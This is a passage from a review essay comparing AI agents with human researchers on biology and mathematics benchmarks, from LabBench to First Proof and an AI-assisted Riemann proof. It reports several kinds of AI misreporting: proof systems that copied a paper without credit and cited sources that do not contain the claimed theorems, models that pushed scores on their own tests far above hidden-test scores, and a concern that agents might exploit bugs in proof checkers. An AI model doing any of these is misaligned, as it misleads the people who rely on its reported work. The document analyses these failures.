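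The set-up may have caused some of the lack of novelty. The community gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which is good for honesty but gives agents less reason to search for a method that works. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many of them shared the same habits. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader's approach, though people might do the same. In TasteVal, neither the experts nor the models used a component that was new to the literature, so people don't always produce more novel work than agents.

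### What newer models have changed

Newer models have improved in some respects, but the evidence on their range of ideas is mixed. Evans found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, explored a wider range than models that answer at once. In Tang and Yang's study, however, the most capable model, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers, although their estimated impact was about the same. The other four were small open-weight models, so the study's averages mostly describe systems weaker than those a scientist would choose today.

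In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) studied agents in a setting closer to real use. They gave groups of agents a field or topic and access to the literature and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take months and didn't claim that everything was new.

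They also argue that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model on that date. This applies to the execution study, whose AI ideas came from a model that is now more than two years old. Current models may have better ideas, and ScientistTwo's results suggest that many of them work when the agent can test and revise them. But ScientistTwo included no human ideas for comparison, and neither Evans nor Tang and Yang had anyone carry out the ideas they studied. So none of the three can show whether a newer model's ideas would lose less of their appeal over 100 hours of work than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did.

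## Laboratory biology: reading results and choosing the next experiment

The Stanford researchers needed about 100 hours to find out whether an idea worked. A biologist may wait weeks for a single result because cells take time to grow, so a badly chosen experiment can waste weeks. LabBench, a test from September 2026, measures how well AI agents choose the next experiment. The agents often understood earlier results but almost never ranked first the experiment that the laboratory itself had chosen.

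### How LabBench works

Gamow Labs, a company that makes biological data and tasks for AI developers, built *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) from 20 decisions in the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. For each one, the researchers gathered the records that existed at the time, withheld the laboratory's interpretation and decision, and wrote 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on that decision. They reworked any task that a model could pass trivially, and biologists checked every task. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* is an older, unrelated set of biology questions.

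In one task, a laboratory had treated cells with four compounds that kill them and measured the cells' gene activity after 15 minutes. One compound had activated NF-κB, a group of proteins that switches on genes during stress and inflammation, far more strongly than the others. The agent had to propose the next two experiments and rank them. A good answer would go like this:

1. Notice how strong the NF-κB signal is.
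2. Recognise that nothing in the records shows whether NF-κB helps to kill the cells or just becomes active while they die.
3. Design an experiment that would tell the difference, such as blocking NF-κB and then adding the compound. If the cells survived, NF-κB would be part of the cause.
4. Rank that experiment first, because there is little point in studying NF-κB further if it is only a bystander.

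Four of the five agents designed such an experiment and then ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra met only four of the task's 20 criteria.

### Results

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of all criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, a tie given that each agent attempted each task only once. GPT-6 Astra took a median of five minutes per task, compared with 35 for Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 scored 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.4%.

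The agents did worst on criteria that called for a choice.

| What the criterion requires | Average pass rate | Share that no agent passed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what something is | 47% | 32% |
| Reconstruct or explain | 38% | 37% |
| Qualify a claim | 33% | 39% |
| Integrate evidence | 31% | 38% |
| Calculate or read out a number | 30% | 46% |
| Choose, commit or rank | 21% | 64% |

No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. On the 70 criteria about experiment design, the best agent, Opus 5.5, passed about six. Reilly and colleagues write that agents "excel" at interpreting past experiments, but this overstates the results, since agents missed more than half of even the easiest type of criterion. The evidence that agents are better at interpreting experiments than at choosing them is stronger than the evidence that they are good at either.

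GPT-6 Astra still passed 52% of the criteria for the tasks' core decisions, many of which concern what existing data show. The finding about new experiments also comes from few cases. Judging by the number of criteria of each type, only three of the 20 tasks are designs, while 13 are analyses and four are reviews.

### What the hints reveal

Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one extra sentence for each of five core decisions that every agent had got wrong. Each sentence pointed to evidence the agent already had but did not state the answer. For the NF-κB task, the sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra then made all five decisions correctly.

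| Task | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|
| Next two experiments (NF-κB) | 20% | 75% |
| Review of a chromosome model | 23% | 64% |
| Choice of possible protein-coding transcripts | 50% | 82% |
| Evidence about DNA motifs | 35% | 60% |
| Choice of DNA preparation | 35% | 40% |

GPT-6 Astra had enough biological knowledge to get these decisions right, but it had trouble identifying which consideration should decide them. The hints supplied much of that judgement. For example, an agent that has already designed the NF-κB experiment has little left to decide once it has been told that the test of cause comes first.

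In the last task in the table, the agents focused on the wrong detail. Before sequencing DNA, the laboratory used an enzyme to cut it into short fragments, and the agents had to pick the best settings for this step from charts of fragment size. All five chose the settings with the larger typical fragment, 238 DNA letters against 210, and ignored a bulge in the chart from poorly cut fragments more than 1,000 letters long. After a hint to consider the whole range of sizes, GPT-6 Astra chose the same settings as the laboratory, but the rest of its answer was no better and its score rose by only one criterion.

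The NF-κB score, by contrast, rose by 11 criteria after a hint about the order of the experiments. Many of that task's criteria therefore seem to depend on one choice, so an agent that gets it wrong loses marks several times for the same mistake.

GPT-6 Astra tried each hinted task only once. It might have got one or two of the decisions right on a second try without help, but probably not all five. It's less clear how useful such hints would be in practice, because Gamow's staff knew the answer when they wrote them, whereas a scientist with a new result doesn't yet know which advice the agent needs. A fairer trial would be to give the agent the same general advice on every task and see whether it still helped.

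### Is the laboratory's decision a fair answer key?

A laboratory's past decision is useful as an answer key because people who knew the project made it with money and time at stake, and an agent is unlikely to find it on the internet. But the laboratory tried only one option, so its records can't show that another would have failed.

A research team's choice of experiment may depend partly on factors unrelated to scientific merit, such as the equipment it owns. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives the example of finding out why the diabetes drug metformin works for some patients and not others. One team might compare the patients' genes and another their gut bacteria. Both approaches are reasonable, and the choice often depends on expertise and resources. An answer key based on the first team's decision would mark an agent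 wrong for choosing to compare gut bacteria.

Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that "there's no right answer" to a request to design the best experiment. Rubric writers can reduce this problem by giving credit for well-reasoned choices that differ from their own. Benchling, which sells laboratory software, writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that good task writers must, among other things, separate a laboratory's idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning.

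Every agent failed the same 182 of LabBench's 406 criteria. Either the agents share blind spots, or some criteria reflect one laboratory's preferences. For five decisions, the hints make shared blind spots the more likely explanation, because the agent could reach the laboratory's choice from the evidence it had. The hints provide little evidence about the remaining tasks.

The best check would be to give the same records to several outside biologists. If most of them made the laboratory's choice, the answer key would be fair, and if they split, the rubric should accept more than one answer. Their answers would also supply the human score that LabBench lacks. Gamow's announcement says that only human experts can reliably choose the next experiment, but it reports scores only for the five agents. A pass rate of 41% doesn't show that biologists from another laboratory would do better.

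### Running the experiment instead

Another way to judge a choice of experiment is to run it. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it tried to make a protein more cheaply using the contents of cells instead of living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The cost fell by about 40% from the previous best, according to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech. Because the cost measured the result, no biologist had to judge GPT-5's choices. But few scientists have ever been able to test that many mixtures, so a good part of the improvement is due to the robots.

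DeepTech also describes a harder trial from November 2026, AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), in which seven models chose 4,079 real experiments at automated laboratories. In one type of task, models mixed solutions to match a target colour, usually within 12 rounds. With four ingredients, 3 of 54 runs in Sydney met the strict standard, as did 15 runs on the equivalent task in Singapore. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met it. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for this kind of optimisation in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment. This gap is a reason for caution about tests that rely on simulated experiments, such as EurekaBench.

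In some runs, the AISLE team secretly introduced a pipetting error partway through. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 such runs. Claude chose the right experiment, repeating an old recipe, and concluded from the different result that the system had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi saw a similar mismatch, attributed it to noise and never recovered. Here the models had trouble using a result rather than choosing the experiment, so LabBench's pattern may not hold once agents can act on what they find.

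These experiments use simple solution chemistry, which is quicker and cheaper than work with living cells. DeepTech reports no human scores for them, and a chemist limited to 12 attempts might also struggle with eight ingredients.

A cheaper option is to use scientists' unpublished experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, an internal test with 21 such results from seven academics. The model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. The correct answer comes from the experiment itself, but a model could predict every result correctly and still be unable to choose the experiment most worth running.

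### LifeSciBench

OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes the largest of the new biology tests, with 750 tasks written by 173 scientists who have PhDs and industry experience. In one task, a scientist sends raw sequencing data for a ring of DNA from a collaborator and asks which protein the DNA is meant to produce. Where an answer couldn't be verified directly, at least 90% of the reviewers in the field had to agree on it. A model gets one attempt at each task, can use the web freely, and passes if it earns at least 70% of the points in the task's rubric.

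The best model in June 2026 was GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, which passed 36.1% of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23.6%. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks and 28.1% of tasks with data files or web links. The two groups contain different tasks, so the files and links may not explain the whole drop, but OpenAI also found that models struggled to extract information from complex figures and long sequence files. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out later and would probably score higher.

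GPT-Rosalind did about equally well on LifeSciBench's design tasks (30.7% passed) and analysis tasks (30.3%), whereas LabBench showed a sharp divide between interpreting results and choosing the next experiment. The two benchmarks don't measure quite the same thing, however, because LifeSciBench's design tasks include designing molecules and DNA constructs as well as experiments.

Nobody has reported how scientists would score on *LifeSciBench*. Liu, Ho and colleagues had 453 further experts review its tasks, and nearly all agreed that they were realistic. That review doesn't show how well the experts would do on the tasks, because agreeing with a rubric is much easier than writing an answer that satisfies it.

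One of their published examples shows how a competent scientist could answer wrongly. A drug company wants to treat Alzheimer's disease by blocking PILRA, a protein on immune cells. An antibody against it worked in mice that had human immune cells in their brains but lacked a normal immune system of their own. The question is whether this result is enough proof of concept. According to the rubric, it isn't, mainly because the mice can't show what the antibody would do to immune cells in the rest of the body.

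The correct verdict earns 5 of the 72 points. The rest are for specific limitations, such as the missing interactions between immune cells and neurons. A scientist who answered no and gave all five limitations listed for the mouse model would earn 41 points, or 57%, but would still fail for leaving out most of the limitations about the rest of the body. Models often have near-misses like this too. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed in fewer than 20% of its attempts. A low pass rate on LifeSciBench therefore doesn't show that scientists would do better under the same rules.

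### BioBasicsBench

On 6 November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw laboratory data, including photographs of gels and bacterial plates, microscope images and instrument readings. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results, because scientists choose which images to publish.

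GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points at a high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 43.8%, according to DeepTech. That is a large gain in one model generation, but GPT-6 Astra still made some basic errors. When it had to count the bacterial colonies on a plate, it missed some and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

In another, GPT-6 Astra had to find the colony that carried the right piece of DNA. Biologists do this by copying a stretch of DNA from each colony and running the copies through a gel, where shorter pieces travel further, so pieces of different lengths form separate bands. The model correctly saw two patterns of bands but mixed them up, so it picked the wrong colony. A scientist who trusted the answer would have grown the wrong bacteria and perhaps noticed only days later.

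DeepTech reports scores for models but not for people. Biologists learn to count colonies and read gels early in their training, so a human lead is more plausible here than on LifeSciBench. People also miscount plates and misread faint bands, though, so the size of any lead is unknown.

### People and Claude on the same problems

Models have beaten experts on some biology exams. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only part of a virology test. BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic released in April 2026, compares people and AI on longer tasks with real data. These tasks involve interpreting results but not choosing experiments.

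Its 99 questions ask about independently established facts, which avoids the problem of a past decision. For example, a solver may have to use a patient's gene activity data to name the virus that infected them, which a separate laboratory test has confirmed. Solvers may use any method, and only the final answer counts. Claude could install software and download data from public databases. Up to five experts tried each question from scratch, and Anthropic does not state a time limit for them.

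At least one expert solved 76 of the 99 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 77.4% of those 76 correctly, and 23.5% of the 23 that no expert had solved. An average attempt by Claude therefore solved about 65% of the whole set, while the experts combined solved 77%.

This comparison favours the experts, because a question counts as solved if any one of them got it right, whereas Claude's score is an average over five attempts. A typical expert must have scored lower than the panel. If five people tried every question, the average expert's score could be anywhere from 15% (if only one person solved each of the 76 questions the panel got right) to 77% (if all five did). Anthropic's conclusion that its models are on par with human experts is plausible, but the published figures can't confirm it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 later scored 81.1% on Vals AI's leaderboard, which would put it above even the panel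 if Vals AI used the same questions.

Claude Mythos Preview solved about 30% (roughly seven) of the 23 questions that the experts had failed to solve. The experts score zero on this set by definition, so any success by a model looks superhuman. Experts would have the same advantage on a set of questions that Claude had failed. Still, the result shows that Claude can sometimes find answers that several specialists missed. It often did so by recognising a pattern from memory where a person would have had to combine several databases.

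Claude was also less reliable on the questions that the experts couldn't solve. Opus 4.6 attempted each question five times. Among the questions it solved at least once, it was right in four or five attempts on 86% of those the experts could solve, but on only 44% of those they couldn't. A scientist who ran it once on a problem that colleagues had failed to solve could easily get a wrong answer, and would have no answer key to check it against.

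## Research mathematics: from First Proof to solved open problems

Mathematicians can check an agent's proof by reading it or having a computer verify it, whereas biologists may need weeks of experiments to test an agent's conclusion. Mathematics is also where a measured human lead has ended fastest. In June 2026 the best AI system solved six of ten research problems that specialists had already solved. By December, AI had helped to settle famous open problems.

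### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own research. Anyone could enter its first round, in February 2026, and nobody verified how much help the systems had from people. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a stricter second round in which they ran every test themselves.

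The ten problems came from fields as far apart as computability theory and metric geometry. Each had a proof of at most eight pages that its authors had found but not published. Before the test, the authors wrote down what was new in their argument and how hard they thought the problem was. They also gave the problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes, and none solved any of the final ten.

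Four AI systems entered, and each had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the proofs, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions that an expert could make without a second review. A correct proof couldn't fail because of poor writing or missing citations.

| System | Developer | Problems passed | Cost |
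|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil is a scaffold around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro that also uses Claude and Gemini. It produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem without the scaffold, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others, so ProofCouncil could plausibly have scored seven without the errors. Technical faults also disrupted Princeton's run.

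Only ProofCouncil passed Problem 3, which amounts to a question about weighted coins. A total weight of 1 is divided among some coins, each of which lands heads with probability *p*. For which values of *p* is there at least a probability *p* that the coins showing heads weigh *p* or more in total, however the weight is divided?

Suppose *p* is 0.4 and three coins each carry a third of the weight. At least two must land heads to reach a weight of 0.4, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. This is less than 0.4, so this one example is enough to rule out *p* = 0.4. To show that a value does work, a proof must cover every way of dividing the weight.

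Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who wrote the problem, suspect that every *p* up to 1/3 works. They could prove it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed that link. It ruled out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved that *p* = 1/*k* works for any whole number *k*. It also proved that 2/*k* works when *k* is at least 6, which appears to be new. Neither the people nor the agent had a complete answer, so a pass on this problem meant a correct and useful contribution.

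### How large the human lead was

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), published in *Nature*, reported the results as a win for humans. But the human score was ten out of ten by design, because the organisers chose only problems that someone had already solved. The ten proofs came from ten different groups of specialists, and probably no single mathematician could have produced them all in a day.

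The time people needed was also a poor predictor of which problems the systems could solve. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11. Larry Guth proved the result in Problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, but no system came close to a proof.

The rules also excluded some of the strongest AI systems, such as Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos, because they weren't public. An OpenAI chatbot had already solved an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős's in May, so the June scores probably understated what the best systems could do at the time.

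### Unsolved problems and missing citations

No system passed Problem 4, 8 or 10. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, told Castelvecchi that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea and sometimes had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. The referees' reports give examples of both. On Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in Guth's proof but not the most novel one. On Problem 10, it had a workable strategy, and a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix the write-up.

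Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suspects that the unsolved problems were further from published work and not necessarily harder. Problem 2 supports this. Richard Schwartz had adapted it from his earlier theorem about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Three systems solved it by translating the published proof into the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

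None of the three gave Schwartz proper credit. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, down to the labels in the diagrams, and never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism. Some citations were also false. On Problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to one of Guth's papers, which does not contain it.

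These faults make a proof hard to judge. A missing citation makes a borrowed argument look original, and a false citation can hide a gap in the proof. The systems also tended to spell out the routine steps and rush through the difficult ones, sometimes justifying them only by appeal to "standard arguments".

### Four months later

First Proof's third round, in October 2026, had ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's costs fell to $1,888, and the costs of OpenAI's model fell to $36.

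Each round has only ten problems, so some of the improvement could come from an easier set. Still, the June result no longer describes the best public systems. The systems' writing improved less. The referees found adequate citations in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

### Problems that nobody had solved

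First Proof's problems had known answers. On 6 October, OpenAI published an internal model's results on open problems. In September, the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the release contained 372 groups of results, and the model had received about 4,000 problems.

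People contributed little to most of the individual arguments. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that about 63% of the 372 results solve the whole problem and another 27% solve special cases. The model fully solved around 6% of the problems it received. Of the results, 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

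They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the true figure is about 11 times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. That would pay for 7 to 73 hours of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the best-known problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the usual estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a given number can never be far wrong. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to being solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

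Alpöge had a larger part in this proof than people had in most of OpenAI's results. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, but it doesn't show that Claude could have found it alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided who should get its $1 million prize for a solution, because its rules predate AI.

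The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it within about a day, in four steps that the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

1. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem that the code proves with the statement in Mathlib and found that they matched.
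4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

One of these checkers took about 28 minutes, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Using several helps because any checker may have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner wrote one of the two checkers that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument.

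### Why mathematics moved first

In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that a computer can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics at almost no cost as soon as a model produces it, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

Even an unreliable system is valuable when its answers are easy to check. OpenAI's model produced nothing worth publishing on more than nine in ten of its 4,000 problems, but those failed attempts used only some of the company's computing time. If the problems had been hypotheses about living cells, each needing a two-week experiment, testing them one after another would have taken about 150 years. The model also needed no instruments or samples to attempt a problem.

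However, checking a proof is quick only if a computer can do it. Journals typically take half a year or more to review a proof, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026), and First Proof had to bring its referees together for two days. Models now do much of the translating of ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes this ability as changing mathematics.

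Easy checking cannot be the whole explanation either. First Proof's entrants wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Most of OpenAI's results came from one agent working for a few hours, so the model had to find a good argument without thousands of tries. Quick and reliable feedback may have mattered more in training, where a model can learn from each proof that passes or fails.

### What this implies for other sciences

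Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, argues that the Riemann proof "changes everything", for the wider world as well as for mathematicians. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

The case for this view is that a hard proof requires a model to keep a long argument coherent, combine distant ideas and abandon approaches that fail. Scientists need the same abilities, and the public models that do well in mathematics are general-purpose. GPT-6 Astra, which solved seven of First Proof's problems in October, also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the routine laboratory tasks in BioBasicsBench.

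Zitnik sees a separate obstacle in biomedicine, where agents have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, and stronger reasoning doesn't make cells grow faster. GPT-6 Astra's trouble choosing the next experiment on LabBench also fits this view, although no biologists took that test for comparison.

Both views can be right, since they differ mainly over how many experiments better reasoning could save. A model that always chose the most informative experiment might need a tenth as many, which would speed up biology a great deal even if each one still took weeks. Nobody has shown such a saving yet. The little evidence from real equipment supports Zitnik's caution, since GPT-5.5 was far worse at mixing solutions in the laboratory than in simulation. Sciences in which a program can score the result, as in REE, are more likely to follow mathematics soon.

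### What remains for mathematicians

People still choose most of the problems. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they know of no experiment that would measure how well AI does it. It is plausible but untested that people do it better. A small piece of evidence against this comes from earlier in 2026, when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a different new result and offered to write it up as a paper.

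Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, stresses that experts must also confirm that a formal proof answers the intended question, even when a computer has checked every step. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a vetted statement of it. Hundreds of less famous problems may each need a specialist to check them.

The evidence for a human role is strongest in explaining results. Romero reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet say why. EurekaBench is meant to measure this gap between a correct result and insight. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences where people can work out what the major AI results mean.

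Even short proofs can have this fault. A referee found that ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". But on Problem 7, about whether a certain geometric complex can shrink to a point, one referee thought ProofCouncil's solution was the closest of the four solutions to a mathematician's paper, and it established more than the other three.

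## Why the comparisons disagree

In October 2026, ProofCouncil, a scaffold built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of First Proof's ten research problems in mathematics. On LabBench, a month earlier, GPT-6 Astra met only 41% of the criteria for reading experimental results and choosing what to do next. The contrast partly reflects what the model is good at, but the two tests also differ in who marked the work and what counts as the human score. The table lists such differences for the nine cases, in 12 rows because three cases include two tests each.

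| Test | Task | Human reference | People | Budget (people / agent) | Grader | Newest leading models | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperArena | Answer questions about AI papers | Matched attempt, with AI help | 3 | 16 hours for 200 questions / 40 steps per question | Model judge | Models of mid-2025 | People |
| RE-Bench | Improve machine-learning code | Matched attempt | 61 | 8 hours per attempt / up to 32 hours | Program | Models of 2024 | Agents at 2 hours, people at 8 and 32 |
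| NanoGPT speedrun (METR) | Train a small model faster | Published results, priced afterwards | 36 | No limit / $10,000 and five days | Program | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best agent up to $3,300, people above |
| REE | Improve scientific programs | Established expert solutions | Developers of 100 solutions | No limit / 12 hours | Program | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | Agent, on 86% of problems |
| NatureBench | Match published results from the data alone | Published results | Authors of 90 papers | No limit / 4 hours | Program | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | People, narrowly |
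| TasteVal | Choose machine-learning experiments | Matched attempt, best per task | 24 | 40 GPU hours each | Program | Claude Opus 5.5 | Agent |
| EurekaBench | Predict and explain data | Published results | Teams behind 26 results | No limit / 4 hours | Program and model judges | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Tie on prediction, people on explanation |
| Shadow evaluation | Write a whole paper | Expert standard | 2 | Months / six days and $3,000 | Authors of the original papers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Both agent papers rejected |
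| Into the Unknown | Write a follow-up paper | Expert standard | 10 | Nobody attempted it / no time limit | Model judge | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | No agent met the standard |
| Stanford ideas studies | Propose a research idea | Matched attempt | 49 | Ten days / 4,000 drafts per topic | Blind expert reviewers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AI before the ideas were tried, nobody clearly after |
| LabBench | Interpret results, choose the next experiment | A laboratory's past decisions | Nobody attempted it | None / one try per task | Rubric | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | No human score |
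| First Proof | Prove research results | Unpublished human proofs | Ten groups per round | No limit / 24 hours in June | Specialists | GPT-6 Astra, in ProofCouncil | People, 10 to 6 in June and 10 to 9 in October |

### The pattern, and what is mixed up with it

Agents lead in REE and TasteVal, and on small budgets in RE-Bench and the speedrun. In all four, a program scores the work and agents can check their progress before they finish. Agents do worst when they have to produce a paper or an explanation that satisfies an expert. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that agents now do better than people on verifiable tasks and still do worse on open-ended ones.

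The table can't establish that, because none of its tests had people and a 2026 model attempt the same open-ended task. People attempted the agents' task under similar limits in only four of the 12 tests, and the only open-ended one of those, the Stanford ideas work, used a model from 2024. The other open-ended tests compared agents with a published result or an expert's standard, which no scientist had to reach under the agent's conditions.

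The age of the models also varies with the type of task, though less consistently. People easily beat the models on PaperArena, whose questions have an answer key, but those models dated from mid-2025. Into the Unknown and LabBench included Claude Opus 5.5, a model that won on TasteVal, and still found large shortfalls, so the age of the models can't fully explain the weak results on open-ended work.

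The evidence about feedback is more direct. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four TasteVal tasks, the two models they tested became half as efficient or worse. Without the scoring method, the models nearly always made their own tests. Opus 5.0 tended to look for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the real scores poorly.

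*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in commercial work. Models built AI agents for jobs such as checking invoices, and wrote their own tests to improve those agents. In 65% of builds, the model reached a near-perfect score on its own test. In builds by Claude Opus 4.8 that still had room to improve, the score on the model's own test rose by an average of 16.9 points, while the score on a hidden test rose by 3.2. A researcher with an open-ended question has no hidden test to reveal such a gap.

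### Whether the human score is an average or a best

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that any claim of "human-level" performance depends on the benchmark and the sample of people. How evaluators combine those people's scores can matter just as much. PaperArena's human score of 83.5% is an average over its participants, while TasteVal uses the best human attempt on each task. First Proof includes a problem only if somebody has already solved it.

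Suppose experts' scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an agent scores 65.

| Human reference | Expected human score | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 60.0 | +5.0 |
| Best of two | 65.6 | −0.6 |
| Best of three | 68.5 | −3.5 |
| Best of five | 71.6 | −6.6 |

Compared with the same pool of experts, the agent is five points ahead of a typical expert and almost seven behind the best of five. The difference between these two results grows when experts vary more in ability. It also grows when organisers pick the best person separately for each task, because then nobody has to be good at all of them.

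This makes TasteVal's result more impressive than it looks, and First Proof's human lead, which pools the work of ten groups, less so.

### Which tasks, and how many

Organisers can also give one side an advantage through the tasks they choose. For example, scientists submitted 920 proposals for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a set of 70 research workflows released in August 2026, and reviewers looked for tasks that were well specified, scientifically sound and not already easy for the newest models. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 30.0% of its attempts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. The Terminal-Bench team writes that every model tested on both benchmarks scored more than ten points lower on this one than on Terminal-Bench 3.0, and that this was deliberate.

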